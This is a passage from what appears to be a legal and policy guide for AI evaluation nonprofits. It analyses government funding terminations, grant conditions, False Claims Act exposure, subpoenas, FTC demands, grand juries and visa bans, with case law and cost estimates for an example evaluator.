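A written opinion from a private lawyer would avoid that disclosure. Mayer Brown recommends recording the reasons for any decision not to register, as evidence of good faith. Such a record could help an evaluator's directors in a criminal case, where prosecutors must prove that a violation was wilful. It would not prevent a civil suit to make the evaluator register.

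## Government grants and contracts, and the conditions attached to them

The example evaluator earns $2 million a year from US federal contracts, the only part of its income that an official can stop with a letter. An agency can end most contracts by "termination for convenience", which lets it cancel work it no longer wants without accusing the contractor of breaking the terms. The Constitution limits an agency's power to end a critic's funding, but lawsuits usually take longer than the research they are meant to save. An evaluator can also lose more than the contract was worth if it signs a certification that the government later calls false.

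### Grants, cooperative agreements and contracts

A US agency uses a grant to support work with a public purpose and mostly leaves the recipient to run it. Under a cooperative agreement, the agency pays for the same kind of work but takes a substantial part in it, for example by helping to design the tests. Under a contract, the agency buys something the government itself will use, such as a report on whether a model can help people write malware.

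Agencies have the most freedom before they sign a grant or contract. A losing bidder for a contract can file a formal protest, but a rejected grant applicant usually has no equivalent. The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of American academic research, returns proposals that do not fit its priorities and, according to NSF (2025), may do so even after outside scientists have reviewed them.

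Many contracts last for one year with optional extensions, and an agency needs no reason to decline an extension. If the agency ends a larger fixed-price contract early, the standard terms require it to pay for finished work, plus a reasonable profit on that work and the cost of winding down. Under a shorter clause for services, it pays only for what the contractor delivered before the end date. Contractors can challenge a termination, but courts presume that officials acted in good faith.

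Under the government-wide grant rules of 2013, an agency could end a grant on its own initiative only if the recipient had broken the terms, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Uniform Grants Regulation* (2026). Revisions in 2020 and 2024 also let agencies end a grant that "no longer effectuates the program goals or agency priorities". NSF has had such a clause in its standard conditions since at least November 2020, but agencies made little use of this power until 2025.

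### Which conditions the Constitution allows

In *Rust v. Sullivan* (1991), the Supreme Court voted 5–4 to uphold rules that barred federally funded family planning projects from counselling patients about abortion or referring them for one. The majority reasoned that the government may pay for one activity without paying for its alternative, and that clinics could still discuss abortion in separate programmes paid for with other money. By the same reasoning, an agency could pay an evaluator to test models for cyber risks and forbid it to spend any of that money on policy advocacy.

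The first *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* ruling (2013) limited the conditions that the government can attach to funding. Congress had offered money to fight HIV/AIDS only to groups that adopted a policy explicitly opposing prostitution, which some groups feared would alienate the people they were trying to help. The Supreme Court struck down the requirement for American organisations, 6–2. It held that a condition may define what the government's money pays for, but may not control what a recipient says outside the funded programme. A group cannot adopt an official belief for a federal project and disavow it in its other work, so the requirement necessarily affected its privately funded speech.

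The government had argued that a group could take the money through an affiliate and speak freely itself, or take the money itself and speak through an affiliate. The Court replied that a clearly separate affiliate would not express the group's own views, and that speaking through a closely linked one would make the group look hypocritical. Justice Scalia, dissenting, saw the pledge as an ordinary way of choosing partners who shared the programme's aims.

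The same organisations returned to the Court in 2020 because the government still required their foreign affiliates to adopt the policy, and this time they lost 5–3. Justice Kavanaugh wrote for the majority that foreign organisations operating abroad have no rights under the US Constitution, and that separately incorporated organisations are legally separate. Justice Breyer objected in dissent that audiences would attribute an affiliate's pledge to the American group with the same name and logo.

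An evaluator that incorporates an affiliate abroad therefore loses some protection against funding conditions. Suppose the example evaluator set up a British charity, and a US agency offered money to both on condition that they officially oppose any slowing of AI development. The American charity could challenge the condition under the 2013 ruling, but the British one could not. If the British charity signed, readers might reasonably wonder whether the American evaluator shared that position. An unincorporated British office would be part of the American charity and could more plausibly claim the charity's rights.

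The Constitution also limits the reasons for which an agency can end an agreement. In *Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr* (1996), a Kansas rubbish hauler said his county had ended his contract because he criticised its officials. The Supreme Court held that the First Amendment protects existing contractors from such retaliation, even if the government could have ended the contract for no reason. The government can still win by showing that it would have ended the contract anyway, or that its interests as a buyer outweigh the contractor's. The Court did not extend the protection to bidders who had no existing relationship with the government.

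### The misinformation grants

On 18 April 2025, NSF announced that it would not support research on combating misinformation that "could be used to infringe" on Americans' speech rights. Congressional Republicans had spent years investigating the field as a supposed front for censorship. In *Trump Administration Cancels Scores of Grants to Study Online Misinformation*, Myers (2025) found no evidence that any of the studies had led to the censorship of conservatives. None of the grant summaries that The New York Times reviewed called for such censorship.

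The NSF's first wave of cuts covered around 430 grants across all subjects, worth $328 million, according to Nextgov/FCW's *NSF cancels over 400 grants covering disinformation, deepfakes and STEM education* (2025). By mid-May the total had passed 1,400 grants and $1 billion. Most of the grants concerned diversity, and scores concerned online content. One cancelled project, at the Rochester Institute of Technology, was designing a tool to detect AI-generated images and videos, which is close to some evaluators' work.

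Indicator's *NSF cuts millions in committed support for misinformation research* gives the most careful count for this field. Its reporter found 136 grants, worth $93.9 million, that the policy might affect, and wrote to every lead researcher. He used 28 replies and public posts to confirm 25 terminations worth $24.5 million, of which about $7.5 million was unspent. He extrapolated that the field lost roughly $30 million, which may be too high because researchers who had lost grants had more reason to reply.

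The choice of grants to cancel looked crude. One project mentioned misinformation in its summary but was producing teaching materials about AI. Another, at the University of Colorado Boulder, studied ways around censorship in China. Evaluators cannot count on officials to read beyond keywords, and words such as "bias", "safety" and "harm" are hard to avoid in their work.

NSF refused to hear appeals, although Myers reported that its own policies allowed them. It reasoned that grantees had nothing to dispute because it had not accused them of a breach. Researchers accused of misconduct would have had more chance to respond than those whose subject had fallen out of favour. Grantees had 30 days to submit their final accounts, and NSF would pay only costs incurred before the termination date.

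### What the courts did about the terminations

The main issue in grantees' lawsuits has been which court can hear them. In a case brought by groups representing thousands of scientists, a judge declined in September 2025 to stop NSF from cutting more than 1,600 grants (Lakhani 2025, *Judge allows Trump to cut more than $1bn in National Science Foundation grants*).

In June 2025, the Northern District of California ordered three agencies, including NSF, to restore grants to researchers at the University of California, which had lost over $324 million according to the court. The order covered grants that the agencies had ended by form letter without a specific explanation and grants that they had ended for promoting diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). In *Thakur v. Trump* (2026), the Ninth Circuit upheld the order only for the DEI grants.

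The researchers whose grants were terminated by form letter had argued that the terminations were arbitrary. The appeals court, following an August 2025 Supreme Court order on health research grants, held that this was essentially a claim for money owed under a contract. Such claims belong in the Court of Federal Claims, which can award money but generally cannot order an agency to restore a grant. Judge Christen added that researchers who had not signed the grant agreements themselves might be unable to sue there either. An evaluator that receives federal money through a university could likewise find that no court can hear its contract claim.

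The DEI researchers had a constitutional claim, which an ordinary federal court could hear. The government argued that it was free to stop funding work it considered against the public interest, as in *Rust*. The judges distinguished between closing a programme and punishing particular views within one. The agencies had left their programmes open and picked out grants to cut because of the views they seemed to express, partly through keyword searches. That probably violated the First Amendment, because the government may not "aim at the suppression of dangerous ideas" even when it awards subsidies.

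The decision did not address misinformation grants. Researchers who held them could argue that NSF objected to a viewpoint, since its policy refers to research that advances "a preferred narrative". NSF could answer that it had stopped funding the whole subject. The same dispute could arise over AI grants. An agency that closed its whole programme of research on loss of control would be fairly safe in court, but one that cancelled only the grants of evaluators with alarming findings would not. To prove that an agency had singled them out, the evaluators would need evidence of how officials chose which grants to cancel.

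### The August 2025 order and the blocked grant rule

President Trump made this kind of selection a regular part of grantmaking in August 2025. His executive order, *Improving Oversight of Federal Grantmaking*, presents the change as a way of "ending offensive waste of tax dollars". It requires senior political appointees to review new discretionary grants and limits expert reviewers to an advisory role. Where the law allows, the grants must advance the president's policy priorities. The order also directs the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets government-wide grant rules, to let agencies terminate such grants for convenience.

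On 29 May 2026, OMB and 41 grantmaking agencies proposed a rule that would let an agency end a grant that did not serve its priorities or the national interest "as they exist at the time of the termination", as quoted by the law firm Greenberg Traurig. The agency could also suspend any award for up to 90 days if it judged this to be in its interest, according to another firm, Akin. Klein (2026) objects in *OMB Imported The FAR's Termination-For-Convenience Doctrine Into Federal Grants* that grantees would face the same risk of cancellation as contractors but would not have contractors' settlement rights.

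The phrase about timing matters because of a ruling that July in *New Jersey v. OMB*, a case brought by 24 states. A federal judge held that the existing rules do not let agencies cancel grants over priorities they adopted after making the award. Feldesman expected an appeal (*Court Ruling Limits Agencies’ Power To End Grants Based on Changing Priorities*, 2026). If OMB adopts the new wording, the ruling will do little to help organisations whose grants include that wording.

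A spending law signed on 2 September forbids OMB to finalise the rule on or before 11 December 2026. The law passed the Senate 90–6 and the House 370–48, according to Nonprofit Brief's *The Grant Rule Freeze Is Now Law* (2026). But in early December, none of the proposed funding bills would have renewed the block, according to the campaign page *Urge Congress to Block the OMB Rule and Support Science*.

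The rule would also let OMB change grant terms across the government without waiting for each agency to amend its own regulations. The Congressional Research Service doubts that OMB clearly has that power over outside organisations under the main statute it cites. The rule covers grants and cooperative agreements, so it would not change the example evaluator's contracts, which agencies can already end for convenience.

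### New terms for the AI Safety Institute's partners

Governments can also attach conditions to unpaid cooperation. The US AI Safety Institute worked with a consortium of more than 200 companies, universities and nonprofits. Members signed research agreements under which they contributed staff and expertise without government payment.

In March 2025, Wired reported that the institute's parent agency had sent members a revised agreement. The agency dropped "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of members, and asked them to prioritise reducing "ideological bias". It also removed work on labelling AI-generated content and tracking where content came from, and asked one working group to develop testing tools to strengthen America's position in AI.

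Members could still study fairness with their own money, so these changes resembled the conditions in *Rust* more than the pledge in the 2013 case. But a member that wanted to keep its seat had a reason to shift staff towards the new subjects, so an evaluator could lose some of its freedom to choose tests even if it received no government money.

### Certifications and the False Claims Act

The False Claims Act punishes people who knowingly submit false claims for government money. A defendant can owe three times the government's loss, plus a penalty of roughly $14,000 to $29,000 for each claim. Private citizens, including the defendant's own employees, can sue on the government's behalf and keep up to 30 per cent of the money recovered.

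A presidential order of January 2025 linked this law to diversity programmes. It requires grantees and contractors to certify that they run no DEI programmes that violate anti-discrimination law, and to agree that compliance is "material" to the government's decision to pay. A false statement creates liability under the Act only if it is material. NSF tells grantees that they need not sign a separate statement, since they certify compliance with the grant's terms by accepting the money.

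The certification covers only illegal programmes, but lawyers disagree about which programmes are illegal. An evaluator might run a fellowship for women in AI research and believe it is legal. If a later administration disagreed, it could claim that every invoice since the certification was false. In May 2025, the Justice Department set up an initiative to bring this kind of case.

The example evaluator would receive $6 million from three years of federal contracts. If the government counted all of that as a loss to the government, the evaluator would owe three times that amount, or $18 million, plus about $0.5 million to $1 million in penalties for 36 monthly invoices. The total would be more than twice the evaluator's $8 million reserve.

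A court would probably award much less, if anything. The government would have to prove that the evaluator knew the certification was false or recklessly ignored the risk that it was, so written legal advice obtained before signing would help the evaluator's defense. The evaluator could also argue that the government received the tests it paid for. The Supreme Court held in *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016) that a requirement is not material just because the government calls it material. Still, a small charity might settle even a weak case because it could not risk losing. Officials could apply the same method to AI by requiring evaluators to certify, for example, that their tests are free of ideological bias.

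### British grants

Britain's AI Security Institute also funds outside research. Its Alignment Project, which began in 2025, offered grants of up to £1 million for research on keeping AI systems under control. Anthropic and Amazon Web Services were among its first backers, so an evaluator that refuses developers' money would need to check where the money for a particular grant came from.

British government departments usually start from a model grant agreement, and its terms are more favourable to researchers than NSF's were in 2025. The recipient owns the intellectual property it creates and gives the government a licence to use it. Either side can end the grant even if the other has done nothing wrong, normally by giving the written notice the agreement specifies. The recipient must return unspent money, but can keep what it had already committed in good faith if the department approves.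 Departments can change the model, so an evaluator's own agreement may differ.

The model agreement also forbids spending the grant on paid lobbying, a restriction left over from a broader plan. In February 2016, David Cameron's Conservative government announced a clause that would have stopped grant recipients from using public money to influence Parliament, government or political parties. Scientists objected that it could prevent them from giving evidence to the officials who had funded their research. The government suspended the plan that April and replaced it in December with narrower standards. The scientists succeeded without a court case, partly because ministers relied on their advice.

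### What losing its contracts would cost the example evaluator

In this example, $1.6 million of the evaluator's $2 million in federal contracts pays for staff and computing, and the other $400,000 pays for a share of rent and administration. Closing the team would take three months because of staff notice periods and computing commitments. The table shows how much the evaluator would draw from its reserves in the first year if the agency paid only for work up to the end date.

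| Notice from the agency | Team closes after three months | Team stays for the whole year |
|---|---|---|
| 90 days | $0.3 million | $1.5 million |
| None | $0.8 million | $2.0 million |

Ninety days' notice would save the evaluator $500,000 in either case. Without notice, it might also have to wait to be paid for work it had already done. Two months of unpaid invoices would tie up another $333,000, so closing the team could require about $1.1 million in cash, or 14 per cent of its reserves.

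A group of the same size that drew half its income from federal contracts could not absorb the loss as easily, because a sudden stop would cost it $2.5 million in the first three months.

### Clauses to check before signing

Publication rights deserve the closest reading, because an agency that controls them can suppress a finding without ending the contract. Grantees can normally publish what they learn, but contractors have less freedom. A standard federal clause for "special works" bars them from publishing or reusing the data they produce without the contracting officer's written permission.

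Stanford University fought a similar restriction in 1991, after the National Institutes of Health demanded control over the release of preliminary results from an artificial heart study. A federal judge in Washington ruled that the demand violated the First Amendment and rejected the government's argument that *Rust* allowed it. This was one trial court's decision, so an evaluator should negotiate its publication rights in advance.

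| Clause | Warning sign | Safer wording |
|---|---|---|
| Publication | the agency must approve each release | the agency has 30 days to comment and may remove only classified or listed confidential material |
| Data ownership | the government owns the tests and results, or can forbid their reuse | the evaluator owns them and gives the government a licence |
| Notice | the agency can end the work at once | 90 days' notice, with payment for commitments the evaluator cannot cancel |
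| Appeal | the programme office's decision is final | written reasons and review by an official outside that office |
| Repayment | the agency can reclaim money the evaluator spent properly | the evaluator returns only unspent or misspent money |
| Certification | a promise to follow undefined policies, or one that binds affiliates | a promise to obey named laws, limited to the funded work |

A small contractor can rarely change the government's standard termination or certification terms, but agencies can negotiate more freely over publication and data. If an agency insists on approving publication, the evaluator can still take the contract, provided it uses separate staff and data for the research it intends to publish.

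## Investigations, subpoenas and visa bans

An investigation can damage even an evaluator that takes no government money. Officials can usually demand an organisation's records without first showing a judge that it has broken the law. The inquiry can bring legal fees, take up staff time and make donors nervous. Confidential sources may also fear that officials will learn their names, and partners may avoid the organisation until the inquiry ends.

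How soon a judge can intervene depends on the kind of demand.

| Measure | Who uses it | When the target can usually go to court |
|---|---|---|
| Congressional subpoena | a House or Senate committee | after refusing to comply, as a defence against contempt charges |
| State investigative demand | a state attorney general | at once in many state courts, and in federal court if the demand is already harming its constitutional rights |
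| Federal Trade Commission demand | the commission | when the commission sues to enforce it, or earlier if it is already suppressing speech |
| Grand jury subpoena | federal prosecutors | before the deadline, by asking the supervising judge to cancel it |
| Visa ban or deportation | the State Department and immigration agencies | quickly for someone inside the United States, almost never for someone refused a visa abroad |

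### Congress and the Stanford Internet Observatory

In April 2023, the House Judiciary Committee, chaired by Republican Jim Jordan, subpoenaed Stanford University over its Internet Observatory. The committee was investigating whether the government had worked with companies and researchers to censor lawful speech. Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, had founded the observatory in 2019 to study abuse of the internet, and its researchers had tracked false rumours about the 2020 election. According to the committee's account, reprinted in The Washington Times, it enforced the subpoena in June 2023 and later questioned Stamos in a transcribed interview.

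Stanford could not simply have asked a court to cancel the subpoena, because the Constitution protects members of Congress from lawsuits over their legislative work. In *Eastland v. United States Servicemen's Fund* (1975), the Supreme Court applied that protection to a Senate subpoena for an antiwar group's bank records. A recipient can refuse to comply, but the House can then refer the case to the Justice Department for prosecution for contempt of Congress, which carries up to a year in jail. The recipient can argue only as a defendant that the committee had no legitimate legislative purpose or asked for irrelevant material. The Servicemen's Fund could not refuse, because the subpoena went to its bank. A committee could likewise get an evaluator's records from its bank, its cloud provider or a developer.

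Private lawsuits added to Stanford's costs. According to Platformer's *The Stanford Internet Observatory is being dismantled*, conservative groups sued the observatory and its researchers three times, and Stanford spent millions of dollars on the defence. America First Legal, founded by the Trump adviser Stephen Miller, filed one of these suits in May 2023. The group announced in *VICTORY — U.S. District Court Denies Stanford Internet Observatory, Atlantic Council* that the judge had refused to dismiss the case and let the plaintiffs start gathering evidence.

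The same judge dismissed the case more than three years after it began, as Techdirt's *Censorship Lawsuit Against Disinformation Researchers Dismissed* reported. By then, several of the researchers had cut back their work or changed jobs. In *Happy July 4 We Beat Stephen Miller in Court*, defendant Renée DiResta blames a political network that combined subpoena power with "expensive and time-consuming litigation".

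The observatory had stopped studying elections long before that victory. In June 2024, Platformer reported that Stanford was winding it down, and National Review reported that three staff remained. Stanford denied that outside pressure had closed the observatory and said the observatory's founding grants were running out. But the pressure may have made those grants harder to replace. Michigan Public (2024) cited a Washington Post report that the observatory had struggled to raise money in an increasingly hostile climate. Even then, Jordan reminded Stanford's lawyer that the subpoena was still in force.

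### State attorneys general

Media Matters for America is a left-leaning nonprofit in Washington that monitors conservative media. On 16 November 2023, it reported that X, Elon Musk's social network, had placed advertisements next to antisemitic posts. Four days later, X sued Media Matters, and Ken Paxton, the Republican attorney general of Texas, announced an investigation into the group under the state's consumer protection law.

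Paxton's office sent Media Matters a civil investigative demand, a kind of subpoena that many agencies can issue themselves. The office asked for records of the group's spending, reporting process and funding for its work on X, and of its communications with X employees. Under Texas law, a recipient can ask a state court to narrow or cancel a demand, or can refuse to comply and wait for the attorney general to sue. A recipient that refuses risks contempt only if it then disobeys a final court order.

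Media Matters instead sued Paxton in federal court in Washington, where it is based. Its staff swore that reporters were avoiding some subjects and that other groups had become less willing to work with them. Paxton did not dispute that the investigation was retaliatory. He argued mainly that the court had no authority over him and that the demand had not yet caused any real injury. In *Media Matters for America v. Paxton* (2025), the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit rejected both arguments and upheld an order blocking the demand. One of the three judges relied only on harm to the group's relations with partners, according to Courthouse News. An evaluator therefore has better evidence of harm if a partner has withdrawn than if its own staff have become cautious.

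Conservative groups have brought similar cases against Democratic officials. First Choice Women's Resource Centers, a religious nonprofit in New Jersey, counsels pregnant women and opposes abortion. In 2023, the state's Democratic attorney general, Matthew Platkin, demanded 28 categories of documents from it, including many donors' names, phone numbers, addresses and employers. Platkin said his office wanted to ask a sample of donors whether First Choice had misled them about its work. His office had received no public complaints about the group.

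First Choice sued two days before the deadline. Lower courts ruled that it had suffered no injury because no judge had yet ordered it to produce anything. On 29 April 2026, the Supreme Court unanimously disagreed in *First Choice Women's Resource Centers, Inc. v. Davenport*. It held that a demand for private donor information harms a group's freedom of association as soon as an official issues it, because donors may stay away and the group may soften its message. A promise to keep the names confidential does not remove the injury, since donors may fear the officials themselves.

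The ruling let First Choice bring its case but did not decide whether the subpoena was lawful. In June 2026, First Choice again asked a district judge to block the subpoena, according to Bloomberg Law's *NJ Pregnancy Center Renews Subpoena Fight Post SCOTUS Ruling* (2026). Alliance Defending Freedom's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Plaintiff's Renewed Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), filed for First Choice, listed the motion for 20 July. No decision had come to light by early December. The Supreme Court also awarded First Choice $12,488 for printing and clerk's costs, a small fraction of what three years of litigation usually costs.

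*First Choice* matters to evaluators of every political leaning. The Trump administration and the American Civil Liberties Union both supported the group. DLA Piper's *Supreme Court rules for First Choice in landmark donor privacy decision* (2026) predicts that the decision will help advocacy groups challenge state investigations in federal court immediately. But the holding concerns donors' identities, so an evaluator that received a demand only for test results would have to show some other present harm to its speech or associations.

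### Pressure through insurers and other partners

Officials can also investigate the companies an organisation relies on. *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024) began after the 2018 school shooting in Parkland, Florida. Maria Vullo, New York's financial regulator under a Democratic governor, publicly urged banks and insurers to reconsider their ties to gun groups. The NRA alleged that she also privately offered to overlook unrelated violations at Lloyd's of London, an insurance market, if it stopped insuring gun groups.

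The Supreme Court ruled unanimously that the NRA could pursue its claim. It held that officials may criticise a group and try to persuade others to leave it, but may not threaten a private company with punishment to make it suppress speech for them. For this ruling, the Court assumed that the NRA's allegations were true. The decision gave other groups a useful precedent, but in July 2025 a federal appeals court in New York held that Vullo was immune from damages because the law had not been clear enough in 2018.

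An evaluator could rely on *Vullo* if an official threatened its insurer, bank or cloud provider. It would need evidence of the threat, which the official might have made only in a private conversation with the company, and a company that depends on the regulator's goodwill may not want to provide it.

### The Federal Trade Commission and Media Matters

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces US competition and consumer protection law. In November 2024, Andrew Ferguson, then one of its Republican commissioners, said it was important for the agency to investigate progressives who were "fighting disinformation". Ten days later, President-elect Trump named him the agency's next chair. On 20 May 2025, the FTC sent Media Matters a sixteen-page demand in an inquiry into whether groups had illegally coordinated advertising boycotts.

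The FTC demanded Media Matters' budgets, methods for judging news sources, communications with other monitoring groups, and "all data sets and code" needed to repeat its analyses. The agency did not explain in the demand which violation it suspected, although the law requires this. Media Matters asked the FTC to withdraw or narrow the demand, but it refused.

The recipient of an FTC demand normally cannot contest it in court until the agency sues. In August 2025, a district judge blocked the FTC's demand to Media Matters as probable retaliation. In October, in *Media Matters for America v. Federal Trade Commission*, the D.C. Circuit refused by two votes to one to suspend that order. The court allowed the early challenge because the demand was already harming Media Matters, some of whose former collaborators had stopped communicating with it.

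To prove retaliation, the group had to show that its speech was protected, that the official action would deter a person of ordinary firmness from speaking again, and that its speech had caused the action. At that stage, the FTC contested only causation. The evidence of motive was unusually strong, partly because senior staff whom Ferguson had hired had publicly insulted the group, one of whom called it "scum of the earth". But the judges stressed that the ruling was preliminary and the facts were probably unique. An evaluator would have a much harder case against an official who kept such opinions private.

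The FTC had sent similar demands to two organisations that rate news websites, the company NewsGuard and the British nonprofit Global Disinformation Index. The U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *Andrew Ferguson targets news media as FTC chair* (2025) records that NewsGuard gave the agency more than 41,000 pages and met with it at least ten times, and that agency staff then wanted more.

On 16 April 2026, the FTC withdrew the demands. It said a settlement with three advertising agencies had resolved the matter, as Bloomberg Law's *FTC Drops Ad Boycott Data Demands Made to Media Matters, Others* (2026) also reported. A competition agency can properly investigate an unlawful agreement among advertisers, but that leaves open why the FTC asked Media Matters for so much. The group dismissed its lawsuit on 4 May after the FTC agreed never to send it a "substantially similar" demand. Media Matters called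 the outcome a complete victory, but no appeals court will now give a final ruling on the FTC's motives.

### What the inquiries cost

By July 2025, Media Matters had spent about $15 million on legal fees in 20 months, according to a New York Times report quoted by Political Wire's *Top Liberal Group Falls Into Crisis* (2025). That figure covers both Musk's lawsuits and the government inquiries, and no public breakdown separates the two. Common Dreams, citing the same report, said donors had become "skittish" and the group had halved its staff.

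The cost averaged $750,000 a month. At that rate, the example evaluator's $8 million reserve would last less than 11 months, even if every donor and client stayed. An inquiry without a parallel lawsuit from a billionaire would probably cost less.

Cooperation can be cheaper, at least at first. If a lawyer reviewed 50 pages an hour and charged $500 an hour, checking the 41,000 pages NewsGuard produced would take 820 hours and cost $410,000. This estimate excludes meetings, the time staff spent finding the documents, and the time lawyers spent reviewing any documents they withheld. It also assumes the agency would be satisfied with the result, but the FTC was not.

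### Grand juries

A federal grand jury is a group of citizens who decide whether prosecutors have enough evidence to bring charges. Prosecutors issue subpoenas in its name. The recipient can ask a judge to cancel, or "quash", a subpoena that is unreasonable or oppressive, but judges presume that a grand jury is acting properly. Under *United States v. R. Enterprises* (1991), someone who claims a subpoena seeks irrelevant records must show that there is no reasonable possibility that the records will help the investigation.

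The Constitution gives confidential sources little protection at this stage. In *Branzburg v. Hayes* (1972), the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that the First Amendment does not let reporters refuse to answer a grand jury's questions about their sources. The Court added that an investigation conducted in bad faith would raise different issues.

In March 2026, Judge James Boasberg found bad faith in a case about the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. Prosecutors had subpoenaed it over building renovations and related testimony by its chair, Jerome Powell, whom President Trump had repeatedly attacked over interest rates. Boasberg found no evidence of a crime and quashed the subpoenas because their main purpose was to pressure Powell, according to a passage of the ruling quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Judge Concludes Grand Jury Subpoena to Fed Had Improper Purpose* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *Judge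 Rejects Subpoenas of Fed in Powell Case; DOJ to Appeal* (2026) reported that the lead prosecutor promised to appeal. Few charities could point to a president's public campaign against them as proof of motive.

A subpoena can also seek confidential records that in effect belong to someone other than its recipient. In June 2026, a New York judge temporarily blocked the Justice Department from obtaining transgender patients' hospital records sought by a grand jury subpoena, the Associated Press reported in *Judge temporarily blocks subpoenas in criminal probe of transgender care at New York hospitals* (2026). The patients' privacy outweighed the investigation's needs, according to Law360's *NY Judge Halts DOJ Bid For Trans Youth Medical Records*. Whistleblowers could make a similar argument about an evaluator's notes, though courts have long given medical records special weight.

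### NSPM-7 and the Justice Department memorandum

In September 2025, after the murder of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk, President Trump issued National Security Presidential Memorandum 7 (NSPM-7) on political violence. The administration presents it as a way to stop attacks before they happen. The memorandum directed prosecutors to pursue FARA cases linked to domestic terrorism. It also directed the Treasury to trace the funding of political violence and help banks report suspicious payments, and the IRS to make sure that no tax-exempt group financed such violence "directly or indirectly". The IRS was to refer groups that did, along with their officers and employees, to the Justice Department.

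NSPM-7 associates violence with ideas including "anti-capitalism", "anti-Christianity" and extreme views on migration, race and gender. Officials could describe many peaceful groups' views in those terms.

On 4 December 2025, Attorney General Pam Bondi issued a memorandum implementing the president's instructions. She told federal law enforcement agencies to search their files for intelligence on antifa, a loose left-wing movement, and pass it to the FBI. She ordered the FBI to compile a list of groups whose acts might amount to domestic terrorism. She also told investigators to identify the financial sponsors of "Antifa-aligned extremists" and pursue any tax crimes. In a letter published by the Senate Finance Committee, Senators Wyden and Warnock wrote that IRS criminal investigators were now working with the FBI to examine nonprofits. They argued that the orders treat political opinions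 as signs of terrorism.

Neither document created a new crime, and a peaceful charity would usually have nothing to challenge until an agent served a subpoena or a bank closed its account. AI evaluators are most likely to be affected if a foundation that funds them also funds protest groups, because investigators tracing its grants could ask its bank for records of every grant. An inquiry can also change focus, as the Singham investigation did when it moved from foreign influence to taxes.

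### Visa bans and deportation

On 23 December 2025, Secretary of State Marco Rubio barred five Europeans from the United States, accusing them of leading efforts to make American technology companies censor Americans. The five were Thierry Breton, a former European commissioner who had overseen EU internet law; Clare Melford, who ran GDI; Anna-Lena von Hodenberg and Josephine Ballon, who ran the German group HateAid, which helps victims of online abuse; and Imran Ahmed, the British head of the Center for Countering Digital Hate. GDI was already fighting the FTC's demand for its records.

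Rubio relied on a power to exclude people whose presence could have serious foreign policy consequences, according to The Express Tribune. Ahmed was the only one of the five believed to be in the United States, where he was a permanent resident and lived with his American wife and child. He sued on 24 December, claiming the government was punishing him for his research. The next day, Judge Vernon Broderick temporarily barred officials from detaining him, according to JURIST's *US federal judge blocks deportation bid against online disinformation researcher Imran Ahmed* (2025). The order gave Ahmed time to argue his case but did not decide whether the government could deport him.

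The others had a much weaker legal position because they were abroad. Under the doctrine of consular nonreviewability, American courts almost never reconsider an individual visa decision, though they are more willing to examine a general policy. In June 2026, Judge Tanya Chutkan let Iranian applicants for permanent residence challenge the rules for carrying out a travel ban, according to Bloomberg Law's *Iranian Green Card Seekers' Travel Ban Suit Survives Dismissal* (2026). An evaluator whose foreign researcher was refused a visa would therefore have a better chance challenging an unlawful policy behind the refusal than the refusal itself.

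Noncitizens already in the country can more easily argue that officials punished their speech. In *AAUP v. Rubio* (September 2025), a federal judge in Massachusetts ruled that the administration had violated the First Amendment by targeting pro-Palestinian academics for deportation. In *Stanford Daily v. Rubio* (2026), brought by a student newspaper and a noncitizen student, the judge wrote that freedom of speech "is not the government's to take".

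Even a researcher who might win in court may be unwilling to take the risk. Some evaluation staff previously worked in content moderation or online safety, and the State Department told consular officers in a December 2025 cable to look for such work when reviewing H-1B skilled-worker visa applications. Those employees may avoid travelling abroad or putting their names on a report, and their employer has nothing to appeal if they do.

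### What officials could demand from an AI evaluator

Suppose the example evaluator has tested an unreleased model under a confidentiality agreement and spoken privately to three of the developer's employees, who believe the company is hiding a safety problem. Officials could ask for the evaluator's test questions, results and software, as the FTC asked Media Matters for its data and code. They could also ask for all its communications with the developer's staff, as Texas asked Media Matters for its communications with X's staff. The second request would expose the three employees even if it did not mention whistleblowers.

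Two cases from the federal appeals court in Boston show that researchers' ability to keep records confidential depends heavily on who wants them. In 1998, while defending itself against the government's competition case, Microsoft subpoenaed two business professors for their confidential interviews with employees of Netscape, a rival. The court refused to order the professors to hand over the interviews. It compared academic researchers to journalists and noted that Microsoft could question the Netscape employees directly.

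Boston College could only partly protect its interviews with former members of the Irish Republican Army. Its researchers had promised to keep the recordings secret until the speakers died. British police investigating a 1972 murder asked the US government for help, and American prosecutors subpoenaed the recordings in 2011. The appeals court rejected the researchers' claim that their promise allowed them to withhold evidence from a criminal investigation. It later cut the number of interviews the college had to surrender from 85 to 11, because the rest were not relevant enough. An evaluator should therefore not promise a source absolute secrecy.

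Commercial work may weaken an evaluator's claim to be treated like a journalist. The FTC argued that GDI was conducting business when it licensed a list of risky websites to clients under private agreements. The example evaluator could face the same argument about the $2 million of testing it does for commercial clients, especially if it does not publish the results.

### What a developer's confidentiality agreement protects

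A confidentiality agreement bars an evaluator from voluntarily sharing a developer's secrets, but it does not defeat a subpoena or an IRS summons. Most such agreements allow disclosures that the law requires, often on the condition that the evaluator tells the developer first.

That notice is the most useful part of the agreement in an investigation, because the developer can ask a judge to limit the demand or restrict who sees the material. The developer will usually have more money for lawyers than the evaluator, and it can explain why the information is a trade secret. But if it wants good relations with the administration, it may consent to the demand. It can also hand over its own copy of the evaluator's private report without asking the evaluator.

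The FTC generally may not publish trade secrets obtained through an investigative demand, but it cannot withhold them from a congressional committee that requests them. A committee can publish what it receives, and the constitutional protection for legislative work makes it very hard to sue over the publication.

The agreement exists to protect the developer from disclosure, so it gives whistleblowers no protection, and the developer may be the party most interested in learning their names. California's 2025 law on frontier AI protects certain employees who report catastrophic risks to state or federal authorities or through internal company channels, but it does not cover reports to an outside evaluator.

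### Preparing before a demand arrives

A demand usually covers everything in an organisation's "possession, custody, or control", in the words of the Texas law. An evaluator can avoid having to hand over some material by never collecting it.

| Record | Preparation | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| Model results | run sensitive tests on the developer's systems and take away only what the report needs | officials can ask the developer for the rest |
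| Whistleblowers' names | let sources contact the evaluator anonymously, or through their own lawyer | details in their messages may identify them |
| Donors' names | store them separately from research files and limit who can see them | the IRS already receives the names of large donors to many charities |
| Messages between staff | set a short, regular deletion schedule and follow it | recipients may keep their copies |

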